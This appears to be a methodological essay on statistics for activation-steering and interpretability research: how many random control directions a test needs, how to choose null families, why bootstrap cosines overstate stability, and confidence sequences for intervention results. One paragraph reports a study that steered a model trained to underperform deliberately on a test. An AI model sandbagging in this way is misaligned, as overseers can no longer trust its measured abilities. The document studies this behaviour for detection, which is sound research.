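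A steering vector's strong effect on a model's behaviour is weak evidence that the vector represents the concept it is named after. Shukla, in *Behavior Is Not Representation*, tested four steering methods on 950 concepts at five layers of a small Gemma model. The intended concept's SAE feature was among the 20 features that contributed most to the steering vector at most 0.4% of the time, which was not significantly above chance. Vectors trained by gradient descent had the largest effects on behaviour but were nearly perpendicular to the concept features.

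These results show that steering successfully with a direction is different from matching it to a labelled feature. They don't show that the model lacks a direction for the concept, just as the absence of a deception feature from one SAE doesn't show that the model lacks a direction for deception.

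## How many control draws does a claim about a direction need?

Researchers need at least 19 control draws to show that a direction beats chance at the 5% significance level, and at least 99 at the 1% level. A control draw is a comparison direction, either random or built from scrambled labels, that goes through the same test as the real direction. The rule that generates the draws, called the null family, determines which explanations the comparison can rule out. Researchers who test against three null families and correct for the three comparisons need about 300 draws per family to reach the 1% level.

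### From ranks to p-values

Suppose that adding a direction to a model's activations raises some score by 4 units. To find out whether this is unusual, researchers run the same test on B control draws and count the number b that match or beat the real direction. If the real direction were just another draw from the null family, it would be equally likely to take any of the B + 1 places in the ranking. The probability that b or fewer draws match or beat it would then be

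p = (b + 1) / (B + 1)

If 2 of 99 control draws score higher than the real direction, the Monte Carlo p-value is 0.03. If none of B draws does, p is 1/(B + 1), the smallest value the test can give.

| Draws per family (B) | Smallest possible p | Smallest p after correcting for three families |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| 19 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
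| 299 | 0.003 | 0.01 |
| 999 | 0.001 | 0.003 |

The last column uses the Holm correction. Testing against three families can triple the chance of at least one false positive, so the correction multiplies the smallest p-value by 3, the next by 2 and the largest by 1. If an adjusted value is smaller than the one before it, it is raised to match. For the smallest adjusted value to reach 0.01, 3/(B + 1) must be at most 0.01, so B must be at least 299. The correction matters when researchers report a result for each family. If they claim only that the direction beats all three, passing each test at 0.01 already keeps the false positive rate at or below 1%.

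Some researchers compute b/B instead, which can give a p-value of zero. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) shows that this usually makes false positives too common. With 20 draws and a threshold of 0.05, a result counts as significant when b is 0 or 1, which happens by chance 2 times in 21 (9.5%). The error is worse when there are many tests. In the paper's example, a study tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 random relabellings each. Even if no gene has any effect, about 30 p-values will be exactly zero, and they will stay at zero when multiplied by a correction factor for multiple tests.

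The ranking argument also fails if researchers select the real direction from many candidates but don't select the controls the same way. Suppose they try 160 directions, keep the one with the strongest effect and compare it with 99 random vectors. If the 160 candidates were also random vectors, the best of them would beat all 99 controls with probability 160/259, or 62%, and the researchers would report p = 0.01. Testing on new prompts would not remove this advantage, because a random vector that strongly affects the behaviour on one set of prompts will usually do so on others. Each control therefore needs to be the best of its own 160 random vectors.

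Using few control draws makes real effects easier to miss, though the p-value is still valid. If 1% of all possible draws would beat the real direction, a test with 19 draws reaches p = 0.05 only 83% of the time, compared with over 99% for a test with 99 draws.

Few draws also make the p-value less repeatable. Its standard deviation over repeated sets of draws is about √(p(1 − p)/B), where p is the value that unlimited draws would give:

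| Value with unlimited draws | Simulation error, B = 99 | Simulation error, B = 999 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.022 | 0.007 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.003 |

With 99 draws, two teams running the same test could easily get 0.03 and 0.07.

### How many draws recent studies use

Recent steering studies often use too few draws for a conventional significance test:

- **One.** Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, based their random-direction control on a single generation run, compared with three for the real directions. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) used one random direction and calls it a limited control.
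- **Three.** Kazei used three random directions and a probe trained on shuffled labels. *GEMS* (2026) used three random seeds.
- **Five.** Gao and colleagues used five random directions in their study of answer letters.
- **Twenty.** Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, drew 20 directions from each of three families and calls the comparison descriptive, not a calibrated significance test.

Random directions can differ greatly in their effects. *GEMS* measured how often steering raised the probability of a group of words across 50 prompts. The real directions raised it 77% of the time on average. Random directions averaged about 48%, but individual ones ranged from 10% to 76%. A study with only one random draw could therefore have found a gap of anywhere from about 1 to 67 percentage points.

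Four of the 18 random-direction results were also statistically significant when tested across prompts. Such a test can show that a particular vector changes the output, which a random vector can do, but not that the real direction has a larger effect than random vectors usually have.

A single control can also distort the size of an effect. The random direction in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* lowered the measured outcome by 6.6 percentage points at one steering strength. Steering towards the outcome raised it by 23.7 points relative to this control, but by only about 17 points relative to the unsteered model.

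### What each null family holds fixed

Researchers choose one rule for drawing a control's direction and another for setting its strength. The first four rows of the table give rules for drawing directions, and the last two give rules for setting strengths.

| Rule | What it holds fixed | What beating it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic: every direction is equally likely | Only the layer and position of the push | Almost any direction would do |
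| High-variance subspace: random mixtures of the leading principal components | The axes along which activations vary most | Any push along the main axes would do |
| Shuffled labels or signs: recompute the direction after swapping labels at random | The texts and the estimator | The texts give an effective direction whatever their labels |
| Random SAE features: decoder vectors of randomly chosen features | The kind of direction that an SAE learns | Many learned features would do |
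| Same length | The length of the added vector | The effect comes from the length of the push |
| Equal disturbance: adjust the strength until unrelated outputs change equally | The side effects on other prompts | The effect comes from general disruption |

Isotropic draws are the easiest controls to generate and usually the easiest to beat. They are almost perpendicular to the real direction, while directions computed from activations tend to share the same few high-variance axes, whatever contrast they were computed from. Beating isotropic draws may therefore show only that the direction came from activations.

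A random control vector with the same length as the concept direction can still be a poor comparison, because a model may barely respond to most directions. The random vector could then have a weak effect on every output, including the one of interest. Scaling each control to disturb unrelated outputs as much as the concept direction does corrects for this, since directions to which the model is less sensitive get a stronger push. The disturbance is usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the next-token probabilities with and without steering, which is zero when they are identical and grows as they move apart.

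Random SAE features are a useful comparison when the real direction is itself an SAE feature. In *Can SAE steering reveal sandbagging?*, researchers steered a model that was deliberately underperforming on a test. The most effective feature recovered 26.3% of the lost accuracy, and its label was about probability word problems involving random selection. A reader of the post asked how much a random vector would have recovered. Steering with random SAE features would separately show how often an arbitrary learned feature does as well.

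### SteerCheck's three families

*STEERCHECK* (2026) is the most detailed study of control draws. In it, Luo, Liang and Xuan tested a difference-of-means direction meant to stop Qwen3-14B from agreeing with users who are wrong. On 128 test items, they measured in logits how much steering raised the model's preference for the intended answer. They set the strength of each direction so that all of them changed the outputs on unrelated prompts by nearly the same amount, measured by KL divergence.

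One study began with 100 control draws from each of three families. With that many draws, the smallest possible p-value after correction was 3/101, or about 0.03, so no result could have met the study's threshold of 0.01. The study then increased the number to 320 per family, or 960 control interventions in total. The real direction raised the score by 4.23.

| Null family | 95th percentile of the effect | Draws that matched or beat the real direction | Corrected p | Standard deviation of cosine with the real direction | Draws with a cosine of at least 0.5 |
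|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | 0.014 | 0% |
| Top eight principal components | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | 0.338 | 7.8% |
| Random signs | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.016 | 0.577 | 25.3% |

The real direction's average effect was significantly larger than those of the first two control families at the 0.01 level, but not the third. In the third family, 4 of the 320 draws had a larger effect than the real direction, which gives a p-value of 5/321, or 0.016. The Holm correction did not cause this failure, because it leaves the largest p-value unchanged. With two such draws instead of four, the p-value would have been 3/321, or 0.009, and the direction would have passed. The 95% confidence interval for the true share of such draws is 0.3% to 3.2%, so more draws could show whether that share is above or below 1%.

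The cosines help explain why the families differ in difficulty. If the real direction lay entirely within the eight-dimensional subspace, its cosines with these draws would have a standard deviation of 0.354 by the 1/√d rule. The measured value is 0.338, so about 90% of the real direction's squared length lies in the top eight components. Draws from this family therefore share most of the real direction's axes, while isotropic draws share almost none.

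Even the isotropic draws raised the score by 1.12 on average, about a quarter of the real direction's effect. A random vector and its reverse are equally likely, so any effect that changes sign with the vector averages out. The remaining 1.12 comes from disturbing the model, regardless of direction. By contrast, the real direction raised the score by 4.23 and its exact reverse lowered it by 3.90, so almost all of its effect depends on the sign.

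### Why random signs often give back the real direction

To make a random-sign draw, researchers reverse each pair's activation difference dᵢ with probability one half and then average:

v = (1/n) Σ εᵢdᵢ, where each εᵢ is +1 or −1

The average draw is zero, so we might expect each draw to have little in common with the real direction. But a draw's cosine depends on its direction and not on its length. Let u be the real direction scaled to length one, and let pᵢ = dᵢ · u be the part of pair i's difference that lies along it. Then:

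- The part of v along u is (1/n) Σ εᵢpᵢ, which has a standard deviation of rms(pᵢ)/√n, where rms is the square root of the average square.
- The typical length of v is rms(‖dᵢ‖)/√n.

Dividing the first by the second cancels √n, so the standard deviation of the cosine is approximately

A = rms(pᵢ) / rms(‖dᵢ‖)

For example, take the two pair differences (2, 1) and (4, 1), whose average is (3, 1). Reversing the second difference changes the average to (−1, 0), which has a cosine of −0.95 with (3, 1). Reversing both gives (−3, −1), with a cosine of −1. Every possible draw lies close to the real direction or its reverse, because the two differences point in similar directions. Here A is 0.995.

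In the SteerCheck experiment, A was 0.606, close to the measured standard deviation of 0.577. Using more contrast pairs would not reliably reduce A, because n cancels out of it. Luo and colleagues also simulated the draws for 21 combinations of model, behaviour and layer, all from two related series of Qwen models. The standard deviation ranged from 0.44 to 0.92, and A predicted it with a correlation of 0.98.

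A direction is hardest to distinguish from its random-sign draws when it is well estimated. A² is at least about 1/(1 + k), where k is the measure of how noisy a single pair is from the earlier formula for split-half agreement. A low k makes the direction reproducible, but it also guarantees that many draws will resemble the direction or its reverse.

### What the failed test shows

SteerCheck's full test, or gate, required both the average effect and the seventh-smallest of the 128 item effects to beat the control draws from each family. The second requirement is meant to catch directions that work on average but backfire on some items. The real direction failed this second requirement against all three families, with corrected p-values from 0.79 to 0.97. Its seventh-smallest effect was −1.5, so steering moved at least seven items the wrong way by 1.5 or more.

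The average beat two families of controls, and reversing the vector reversed the effect, so the failure does not show that steering had no effect. It also does not show that the average effect was independent of the labels, because all four random-sign draws that beat the real direction were similar to it, with cosines of 0.80 to 0.93.

The test may also have been too insensitive. Luo and colleagues built artificial directions with a known cosine to the gradient, the direction in which the score rises fastest. A version of the test with 100 draws per family and a looser threshold detected a direction with a cosine of 0.20, but not one with 0.15. The real direction's cosine was 0.154. Luo and colleagues did not measure how often the requirement on the worst items would detect a real effect, so failing it is weak evidence that the direction is not specific.

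Taken together, the 960 draws are evidence against a claim that this vector is unique. The table groups them by their cosine with the real direction and shows some of the groups.

| Average cosine with the real direction | Number of draws | Average effect | Share of the real effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.88 | 31 | −3.40 | −80% |
| 0.00 | 374 | 1.23 | 29% |
| 0.30 | 82 | 3.07 | 73% |
| 0.49 | 63 | 3.60 | 85% |
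| 0.90 | 26 | 4.13 | 97% |

Directions about 73 degrees from the real one had almost three quarters of its effect. The groups mix draws from different families, so the angle to the real direction may not explain the whole pattern. Even so, a direction can clearly outperform isotropic draws while many other directions work nearly as well.

### Could anything pass?

A failed test means little if no direction could pass it, so Luo and colleagues also ran positive controls. They built directions that make a model continue English text in French, which they expected to pass, and directions for making text less toxic, which they expected to do less well. They used 999 draws per family and 512 test items in each of two models, Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

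The French direction passed the full test in both models. Its 26th-smallest item effect was positive, at 7.17 in Qwen and 0.53 in DeepSeek. The toxicity direction passed in DeepSeek but not in Qwen. All three passing results failed a conservative check that allowed one sign of a pair to be slightly more likely than the other.

The positive controls also used a different rule for random signs. In every block of 16 pairs, the researchers gave exactly eight a plus and the other eight a minus, instead of choosing each sign independently. Hemerik and Goeman (2014), in *Exact testing with random permutations*, explain why such balanced schemes can give p-values that are too small. The usual guarantee for the p-value requires the possible relabellings to form a group, which means that the set includes leaving the data unchanged and that applying any two relabellings in turn gives another one in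 the set. Independent sign flips meet this condition, but balanced flips do not, because applying the same balanced pattern twice restores the original data, in which every sign is plus.

The algebra shows how this could happen for directions. If the signs in a block add up to zero, anything that all its pairs share cancels exactly. The difference of means is meant to capture that shared part, so balanced draws tend to resemble the real direction less than independent draws do. The positive controls show that directions can pass a test of this general form, including its requirement on the worst items, but they don't show that a direction could pass the version with independent signs.

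### Twenty draws at 109 settings

Raj used three null families in a larger study of the trade-off between changing a behaviour and damaging a model's other abilities. The study covered seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination, in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each behaviour, Raj chose the layer where steering worked best, then the strength that changed the behaviour most while keeping accuracy losses on three benchmarks within 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. Raj then tested these settings, unchanged, on new questions.

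The changes in behaviour carried over well to new questions. The probability of the intended answer rose by an average of 0.125 on the questions used for selection and 0.124 on new ones. The limits on accuracy loss held less well. With a limit of 1 percentage point, only 9 of 24 settings both changed the behaviour and stayed within the limit on new data, compared with 40 of 55 at a limit of 3 points and 43 of 56 at 5 points.

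Raj compared each of the 109 distinct settings with 20 draws from each family. The table shows how many settings had a real direction that exceeded the 97.5th percentile of the draws.

| Null family | All models | Model with the lowest share |
|---|---|---|
| Random, same length | 105 of 109 (96%) | Llama 3.1 (91%) |
| Random, equal disturbance of unrelated outputs | 92 of 109 (84%) | Mistral (80%) |
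| Shuffled labels, same length | 79 of 109 (72%) | Llama 3.1 (53%) |

Twenty draws are too few to estimate a 97.5th percentile. A direction with no special effect would beat all 20 draws, and so exceed their 97.5th percentile, at least 1 time in 21 (4.8%), rather than the intended 2.5%. At that rate, about 5 of the 109 settings would pass by chance. The actual counts are far higher, which is good evidence that real directions usually have a larger effect than the controls, but it isn't conclusive for any single setting. The settings are not independent, because they reuse 28 directions, one for each behaviour in each model. Raj also chose each layer and strength to suit the real direction and tested the controls at the same settings, which gives the real direction an advantage.

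Raj also reports that the controls had average gains close to zero. This is weaker evidence than the counts. A random vector and its reverse are equally likely, so controls with large positive and negative effects would also average about zero.

The SteerCheck results fit the order of the families. Random directions were harder to beat when matched to the real direction on how much they disturbed unrelated outputs than when matched on length, and directions from shuffled labels were the hardest to beat. Some of the shuffled directions that did as well as the real one may have been close to it. A study that used only length-matched random directions would have reported success at 96% of settings.

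All three comparisons used multiple-choice questions. When the models wrote free text, steering towards hallucination and steering away from it both raised the average hallucination score, from 1.86 to about 2.08 on a scale from 0 to 4. Because the score rose about equally either way, the effect looks more like general disruption than control over hallucination.

### What more draws cannot fix

More draws make a comparison more precise, but they don't correct a poorly chosen null family. A thousand isotropic draws would show more precisely that a direction outperforms nearly perpendicular vectors, but not whether it outperforms other directions computed from the same activations. With random signs, more draws would better estimate how often a relabelled direction does as well as the real one, but about a quarter of the relabelled directions would still have a cosine of at least 0.5 with it.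 Luo and colleagues therefore recommend reporting A and the distribution of these cosines alongside the p-value. Both can be computed from the stored activations without running the model again.

Control draws also can't replace new prompts, because every draw is tested on the same items as the real direction. Luo and colleagues showed this with 64 facts, each presented once by a user who had it wrong and once by a user who had it right. They tested directions in two models and scored each in two ways. In all four cases, steering raised the score for the correct answer when the user was wrong. In three of them, it also lowered that score when the user was right, which suggests that the direction made the model oppose the user instead of correcting mistakes. The study had 320 draws per family, but the evidence for this explanation came from the prompts in which the user was right.

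Results can also fail to carry over to other models. When Luo and colleagues built new directions from a separate set of factual claims, steering raised the average score in Qwen but lowered it in Gemma. The direction selected in DeepSeek did not pass their tests either, and none of the three models showed an accuracy improvement that met their criteria.

Even within one family of models, the steering layer and strength can determine the result. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, steered five Qwen3 models of increasing size towards concepts such as cities, people and objects. A concept passed if its direction favoured it over a comparison concept, the comparison concept's direction did the reverse, and random directions did neither. The table shows the share of concepts that passed when the researchers fixed the layer and relative strength in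 advance, and when they chose both using other concepts.

| Model size (parameters) | Fixed in advance | Chosen using other concepts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 50% | 71% |
| 1.7 billion | 88% | 100% |
| 4 billion | 25% | 79% |
| 8 billion | 50% | 79% |
| 14 billion | 25% | 75% |

When settings were chosen for each model, the effect of steering showed no significant trend with model size, although a moderate increase remained possible. The first results, which used fixed settings, could suggest that larger models are harder to steer. Running more random directions at those fixed settings would have measured the pass rates more precisely, but the rates would still have been misleading.

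## How should a study measure and report the uncertainty of a direction?

A study should repeat its whole estimation procedure on groups of examples that have no topics or authors in common, and report how well the resulting directions agree. The researchers first need to define what the direction is meant to estimate, because this determines which examples belong in separate groups.

### Define the target and split the data to match

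A usable definition of a direction specifies the model, layer, token position, contrast, estimator and the kind of text that the claim covers. For example, "the refusal direction" omits most of these details, but "the difference in mean activation at the last prompt token of layer 15 between refused and answered English requests, whoever wrote them" is specific enough to test. Because this claim covers any author, the two halves of the data need to differ in author as well as topic. If the claim also covers any wording of the instructions, the halves need to differ in that wording too.

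A study should keep related sentences together when it splits its data, because they share some of their noise. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* took a similar precaution in a test with artificial users who all judged the same pool of responses. It held out whole prompts, together with every response to them. If it had split the data by individual comparison, the same responses would have appeared in both the training and test sets, and a model could have scored well by memorising which ones usually won.

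Researchers should choose the layer and token position using a separate group of topics that is not used to measure agreement. This choice can also be unstable. When Said and colleagues divided their topics in twenty ways, 18 of the divisions gave a usable layer for Yoruba text in the smallest Gemma model, but they yielded 12 different layers. Each refit should therefore repeat every step that uses the data, including standardising, tuning penalties, and choosing the layer or sparse autoencoder feature. The study can then report how often the refits led to the same layer, along with the agreement at the layer it finally used.

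The agreement figure also needs a confidence interval. Said and colleagues used a jackknife, which leaves out each topic in turn, recalculates the agreement, and estimates its standard error from the spread of the results. In simulations, their nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 93.3% to 99.7% of the time. But Said and colleagues kept the selected layer fixed, so their published intervals don't include the uncertainty from choosing it.

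### Why bootstrap directions look too stable

The bootstrap is a more common way to measure uncertainty. Researchers draw n examples with replacement from the original n, so some appear several times and others not at all. They then refit the direction on this sample and repeat the process. Comparing these directions with the original by cosine similarity is misleading because they share the original's noise.

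Suppose that the concept makes no difference at all, so the n paired activation differences d₁, …, dₙ are pure noise. If the noise is spread over thousands of dimensions, these differences are nearly perpendicular to each other. Let them all have length ℓ. The original direction v and a bootstrap direction v* are

v = (1/n) Σ dᵢ and v* = (1/n) Σ wᵢdᵢ

where wᵢ is the number of times that pair i appears in the resample. The average of wᵢ is 1, and the average of wᵢ² is about 2. Only the products of each difference with itself matter, so on average:

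- v · v = ℓ²/n
- v* · v = ℓ²/n
- v* · v* = 2ℓ²/n

The cosine between the bootstrap direction and the original is therefore about 1/√2, or 0.71, even though the data contain no real direction. For two bootstrap directions, a pair's counts in the two resamples have an average product of 1, so the dot product of the directions is also ℓ²/n. Dividing by the product of their lengths, 2ℓ²/n, gives a cosine of 0.5.

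Using disjoint halves avoids the problem because each pair appears in only one half. No difference is multiplied by itself, so the expected cosine is zero when there is no signal.

When there is a signal, the same calculation gives a cosine of about 1/√(2 − R) between a bootstrap direction and the original, where R is the reliability of the original. For two bootstrap directions, it gives 1/(2 − R).

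| Reliability | Bootstrap direction and original | Two bootstrap directions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.91 |

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* fitted probes for six moral concepts, such as care and fairness, using 32 pairs for each. It then refitted each probe on 200 bootstrap samples and called a direction stable if its average cosine with the original was above 0.8. For a difference of means, a cosine of 0.8 corresponds to a reliability of only 0.44. The early layers, which the paper calls borderline, scored 0.74 to 0.80, equivalent to reliabilities of 0.17 to 0.44. These conversions are rough because probe weights are not averages, but a cosine of 0.74 is clearly much closer to no signal than it looks.

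The paper's main result is that the six directions have an average cosine of about 0.26 at the stable layers, so the model does not represent them all as one moral direction. If the reliabilities were as low as 0.44, the attenuation formula would raise that average to 0.59. The six targets would still not be identical, but they would overlap more than twice as much as reported.

The bootstrap is still useful for measuring the noise itself. The average squared length of v* − v estimates the noise in v, so for a difference of means

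R ≈ 1 − average of ‖v* − v‖² / ‖v‖²

This is about zero when there is no signal. As with splitting, researchers need to resample whole topics or authors instead of single pairs.

### Lessons from repeated searches for circuits

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) tested the stability of circuits, which are small sets of connections that researchers believe carry out a task inside a model. To score a connection, researchers replace the value passing through it with its value on an altered input and measure how much the model's output changes. They then average the scores over many inputs and keep the most important connections. Like a direction, the circuit is an estimate that depends on which inputs they used.

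Méloux and colleagues studied three language tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. They made 100 bootstrap datasets and reran the entire circuit search on each. They also ran the search on new datasets of the same kind and on paraphrased prompts. They compared pairs of circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. They measured each circuit's error as the share of inputs on which its output differed from the full model's.

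| What changed between searches | Average Jaccard index | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap samples of one dataset | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| New datasets | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

The first row shows that a single search does not reliably identify which connections matter. The order of the rows is harder to explain. Bootstrap samples share noise, so circuits from them should agree more than circuits from new datasets, but they agree less. The tests may have differed in some other way, such as the amount of data. The paraphrasing test also covered only two of the three tasks.

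Changing the search settings could have an even larger effect. For a task about comparing years, two settings in one Llama model gave circuits of 10 and 28 connections that shared only 3 connections (a Jaccard index of 0.086). Their errors were almost the same, at 0.20 and 0.19, so two very different circuits can perform equally well, just as two very different directions can.

Much of the instability probably comes from the final step of selecting which connections to keep in the circuit. Even if the standard deviation of a connection's score across inputs is as large as its mean, averaging over 100 inputs reduces the standard error to about 10% of the mean. But connections near the cut-off can still move in or out of the circuit. A difference of means at a fixed layer avoids this problem, but choosing the best layer or sparse autoencoder feature reintroduces it, which is another reason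 to repeat these choices in every refit.

Three of the paper's recommendations apply directly to directions: report how results vary under resampling, show how they depend on the settings, and vary the strength of the intervention. Its suggested standard for a stable circuit, an average Jaccard index above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples, does not apply to directions. Méloux and colleagues call the figure tentative. For directions, a cosine of 0.8 can correspond to a reliability of 0.44 or 0.75, depending on which bootstrap directions are compared.

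A study can also report uncertainty about which concept a direction represents. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) labels parts of image models with the concept that best matches their activity. It repeats the labelling on 100 bootstrap samples and reports the smallest set of labels that accounts for at least 95 of the results. The method also works for directions, and it would show when "refusal" and "harm" fit about equally well. The paper's guarantee that the set contains the right concept assumes the 100 results are independent. But they all come from one dataset, so if that dataset is misleading, most of them can be wrong together.

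### Compare estimators, nuisance features and formats

To compare estimators, researchers should apply them to the same splits. Otherwise, a difference between two halves of the data could look like a difference between methods. Researchers also need to convert probe weights fitted to standardised activations back to the original coordinates before computing cosines.

If a method starts from random weights, comparisons between its settings also need to use the same seeds. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, changing only the starting weights moved validation accuracy by about 0.03, while changing the penalties moved it by about 0.001. If each penalty had been run with a different seed, picking the most accurate run would mostly have meant picking the best starting weights.

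*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), recommends checking that steering vectors are stable across strengths, seeds and paraphrases, and that probes are stable across seeds and samples of training data. Steering vectors also need to be checked across samples, because one computed as a difference of means would be identical across seeds even if it were mostly noise.

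Agreement between samples can't reveal a nuisance feature, an unwanted property that differs between the two classes. *Reward Basis Decomposition* found an extreme case in the published code for an earlier method that learns several directions from people's preferences. The code stored preferred responses as plain text but rejected ones as lists, so the rejected responses reached the model with extra brackets and quotation marks. All the learned directions converged on this formatting difference. Held-out accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59% when the researchers formatted both sides the same way.

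A study can check directly for nuisance features by building a direction for each suspected one, such as length, punctuation or answer letter, and reporting its cosine with the concept direction. It should also report any cut-off for rejecting a layer. When Said and colleagues tried four limits on overlap with sentence length, from 0.10 to 0.25, which layer was selected, or whether one was available, changed in 8 of 24 cases.

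The last check is to test the direction on new formats and models. If a language model wrote the examples, the choice of that model is part of the format. *Reward Basis Decomposition* recommends either naming the model and using it throughout, or averaging the directions obtained with several models. For each new model tested, researchers should report results for both the original vector, where the activation spaces allow it, and a vector refitted on that model.

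### Confidence intervals that allow early stopping

Intervention results need their own measure of uncertainty. Researchers often check a steering or ablation experiment as it runs and stop when the result looks clear. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid only for a sample size fixed in advance, so stopping this way makes false conclusions more likely.

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, addresses this with confidence sequences. A 95% confidence sequence gives an interval after every run, with at least a 95% chance that all of these intervals contain the true average. Researchers can therefore stop whenever they like. For scores between 0 and 1, the simplest version gives the average so far, plus or minus

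√[ln(2/δₙ) / (2n)], where δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²)

Here n is the number of runs so far, δ is the total allowed chance of error, such as 0.05, and the values of δₙ add up to δ over all possible stopping points. After 5,000 runs, the margin is 0.046, compared with 0.019 for the corresponding interval with a fixed sample size.

A second version, based on betting, gives narrower intervals when the scores vary little. For every candidate value m of the true average, we start with a stake of 1 and multiply it after each run by

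1 + λ(Y − m)

where Y is the new score and λ is a bet based only on earlier runs. If m is correct, the bets are fair, and the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. We can therefore rule out any m whose stake does so.

Asiaee tested both versions on a small classifier of handwritten digits and on GPT-2. In the classifier test, a compressed version of the model had to match the original's predictions while the researcher swapped internal values between images. In the GPT-2 test, copying the activations of 13 attention heads from a normal prompt had to restore the model's behaviour on an altered prompt. The table gives the number of runs needed to establish each claim with 95% confidence.

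| Claim | Simple version | Betting version |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed classifier matches at least 90% of the time | 1,141 | 64 |
| Compressed classifier matches at least 95% of the time | 6,888 | 252 |
| GPT-2 heads restore at least 90% of the behaviour | 1,875 | 102 |

Betting reduced the number of runs by a factor of 10 to 30. Part of this reduction is due to how cautious the simple version is. The compressed classifier matched the original 99% of the time, so a fixed sample of about 230 runs would have been enough for the first claim. Betting still needed fewer runs, and it did not require choosing the number in advance.

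Even a precise interval applies only to the intervention tested. The compressed classifier matched 99% of the time when each internal value had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 69% of the time when the chance was 50%. A steering study should therefore state the steering strength its interval covers. If it tests several layers and reports the best, it can divide δ by the number of layers tested to correct for choosing the best one.

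Confidence sequences don't measure the uncertainty of the direction. Testing one steering vector on a thousand prompts can measure that vector's effect precisely. To show that the method usually produces effective vectors, researchers need to fit vectors to several separate groups of examples and treat each vector as one observation.

### An invented audit

Suppose a team has 120 contrast pairs for honesty, with four pairs on each of 30 topics. It chose the layer and token position using other topics. It repeatedly splits the topics into two groups of 15, computes a difference of means from each group, and finds an average agreement of 0.60 between the two. The Spearman–Brown correction gives a reliability of 0.75 for the full set.

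Other ways of measuring stability would have given higher figures. Dividing each topic's pairs between the two halves would have given an agreement of 0.78 if half of the noise came from the choice of topics. Comparing bootstrap directions with the original direction would have given 0.89.

The team can also use the agreement to calculate how much more data it needs. With 15 topics per half, an agreement of 0.60 gives k = 10 topics in the split-half formula, so a reliability of 0.90 would take about 90 topics with four pairs on each. Writing more pairs on the existing 30 topics would help less.

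The team then compares this direction with a truthfulness direction from the same layer, built by other authors from texts on different topics. The second direction has a reliability of 0.65, and the observed cosine between the two is 0.45. The noise ceiling and corrected cosine are

√(0.75 × 0.65) = 0.70 and 0.45 / 0.70 = 0.64

The estimated angle between the targets is therefore about 50 degrees, compared with 63 degrees between the two vectors. Suppose a jackknife over the topics, which recalculates all three inputs each time, gives a 95% interval of 0.44 to 0.84 for the corrected cosine. The team can then claim that the two targets overlap but differ for these two text sources, this layer and this estimator. It cannot claim that the model represents honesty and truthfulness separately, because the difference could come from the datasets' wording. Testing that would require several wordings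 of each contrast.

The correction assumes that the errors in the two directions are independent. This is plausible here because the texts have different authors and topics. If the team had used the same topics for both directions, the errors might have been correlated. For the same observed cosine, a correlation of 0.3 would lower the estimated true cosine from 0.64 to 0.52, and a correlation of 0.5 would lower it to 0.43.

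### What to report

Researchers can compute many of these items from stored activations. Control draws and tests on new formats usually take the most compute, because they require running the model again.

| Item | Error it catches | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Full definition of the target | Comparing directions that estimate different things | None |
| Agreement between halves with separate topics and authors, with the number of each | Mistaking sampling noise for a property of the model | Refits on stored activations |
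| How often each layer and position wins on separate data | Reporting a lucky choice | Extra examples and refits |
| Interval from leaving out each topic or author | Treating a rough figure as exact | One set of refits per group |
| Several estimators on identical splits | Mistaking an effect of the method for one of the concept | More refits |
| Cosines with length, punctuation and other nuisance directions | A stable direction for the wrong property | Labels for each feature |
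| Noise ceiling for every comparison between directions | Mistaking noise for a difference between concepts | A reliability estimate for both directions |
| Results on new formats, text sources and models | A direction that depends on its prompts or model | New texts and model runs |
| Control draws from each null family | An effect that many other directions would have | A full set of model runs per draw |
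| Confidence sequence for each intervention effect | False certainty from stopping at a good moment | Little extra computation |
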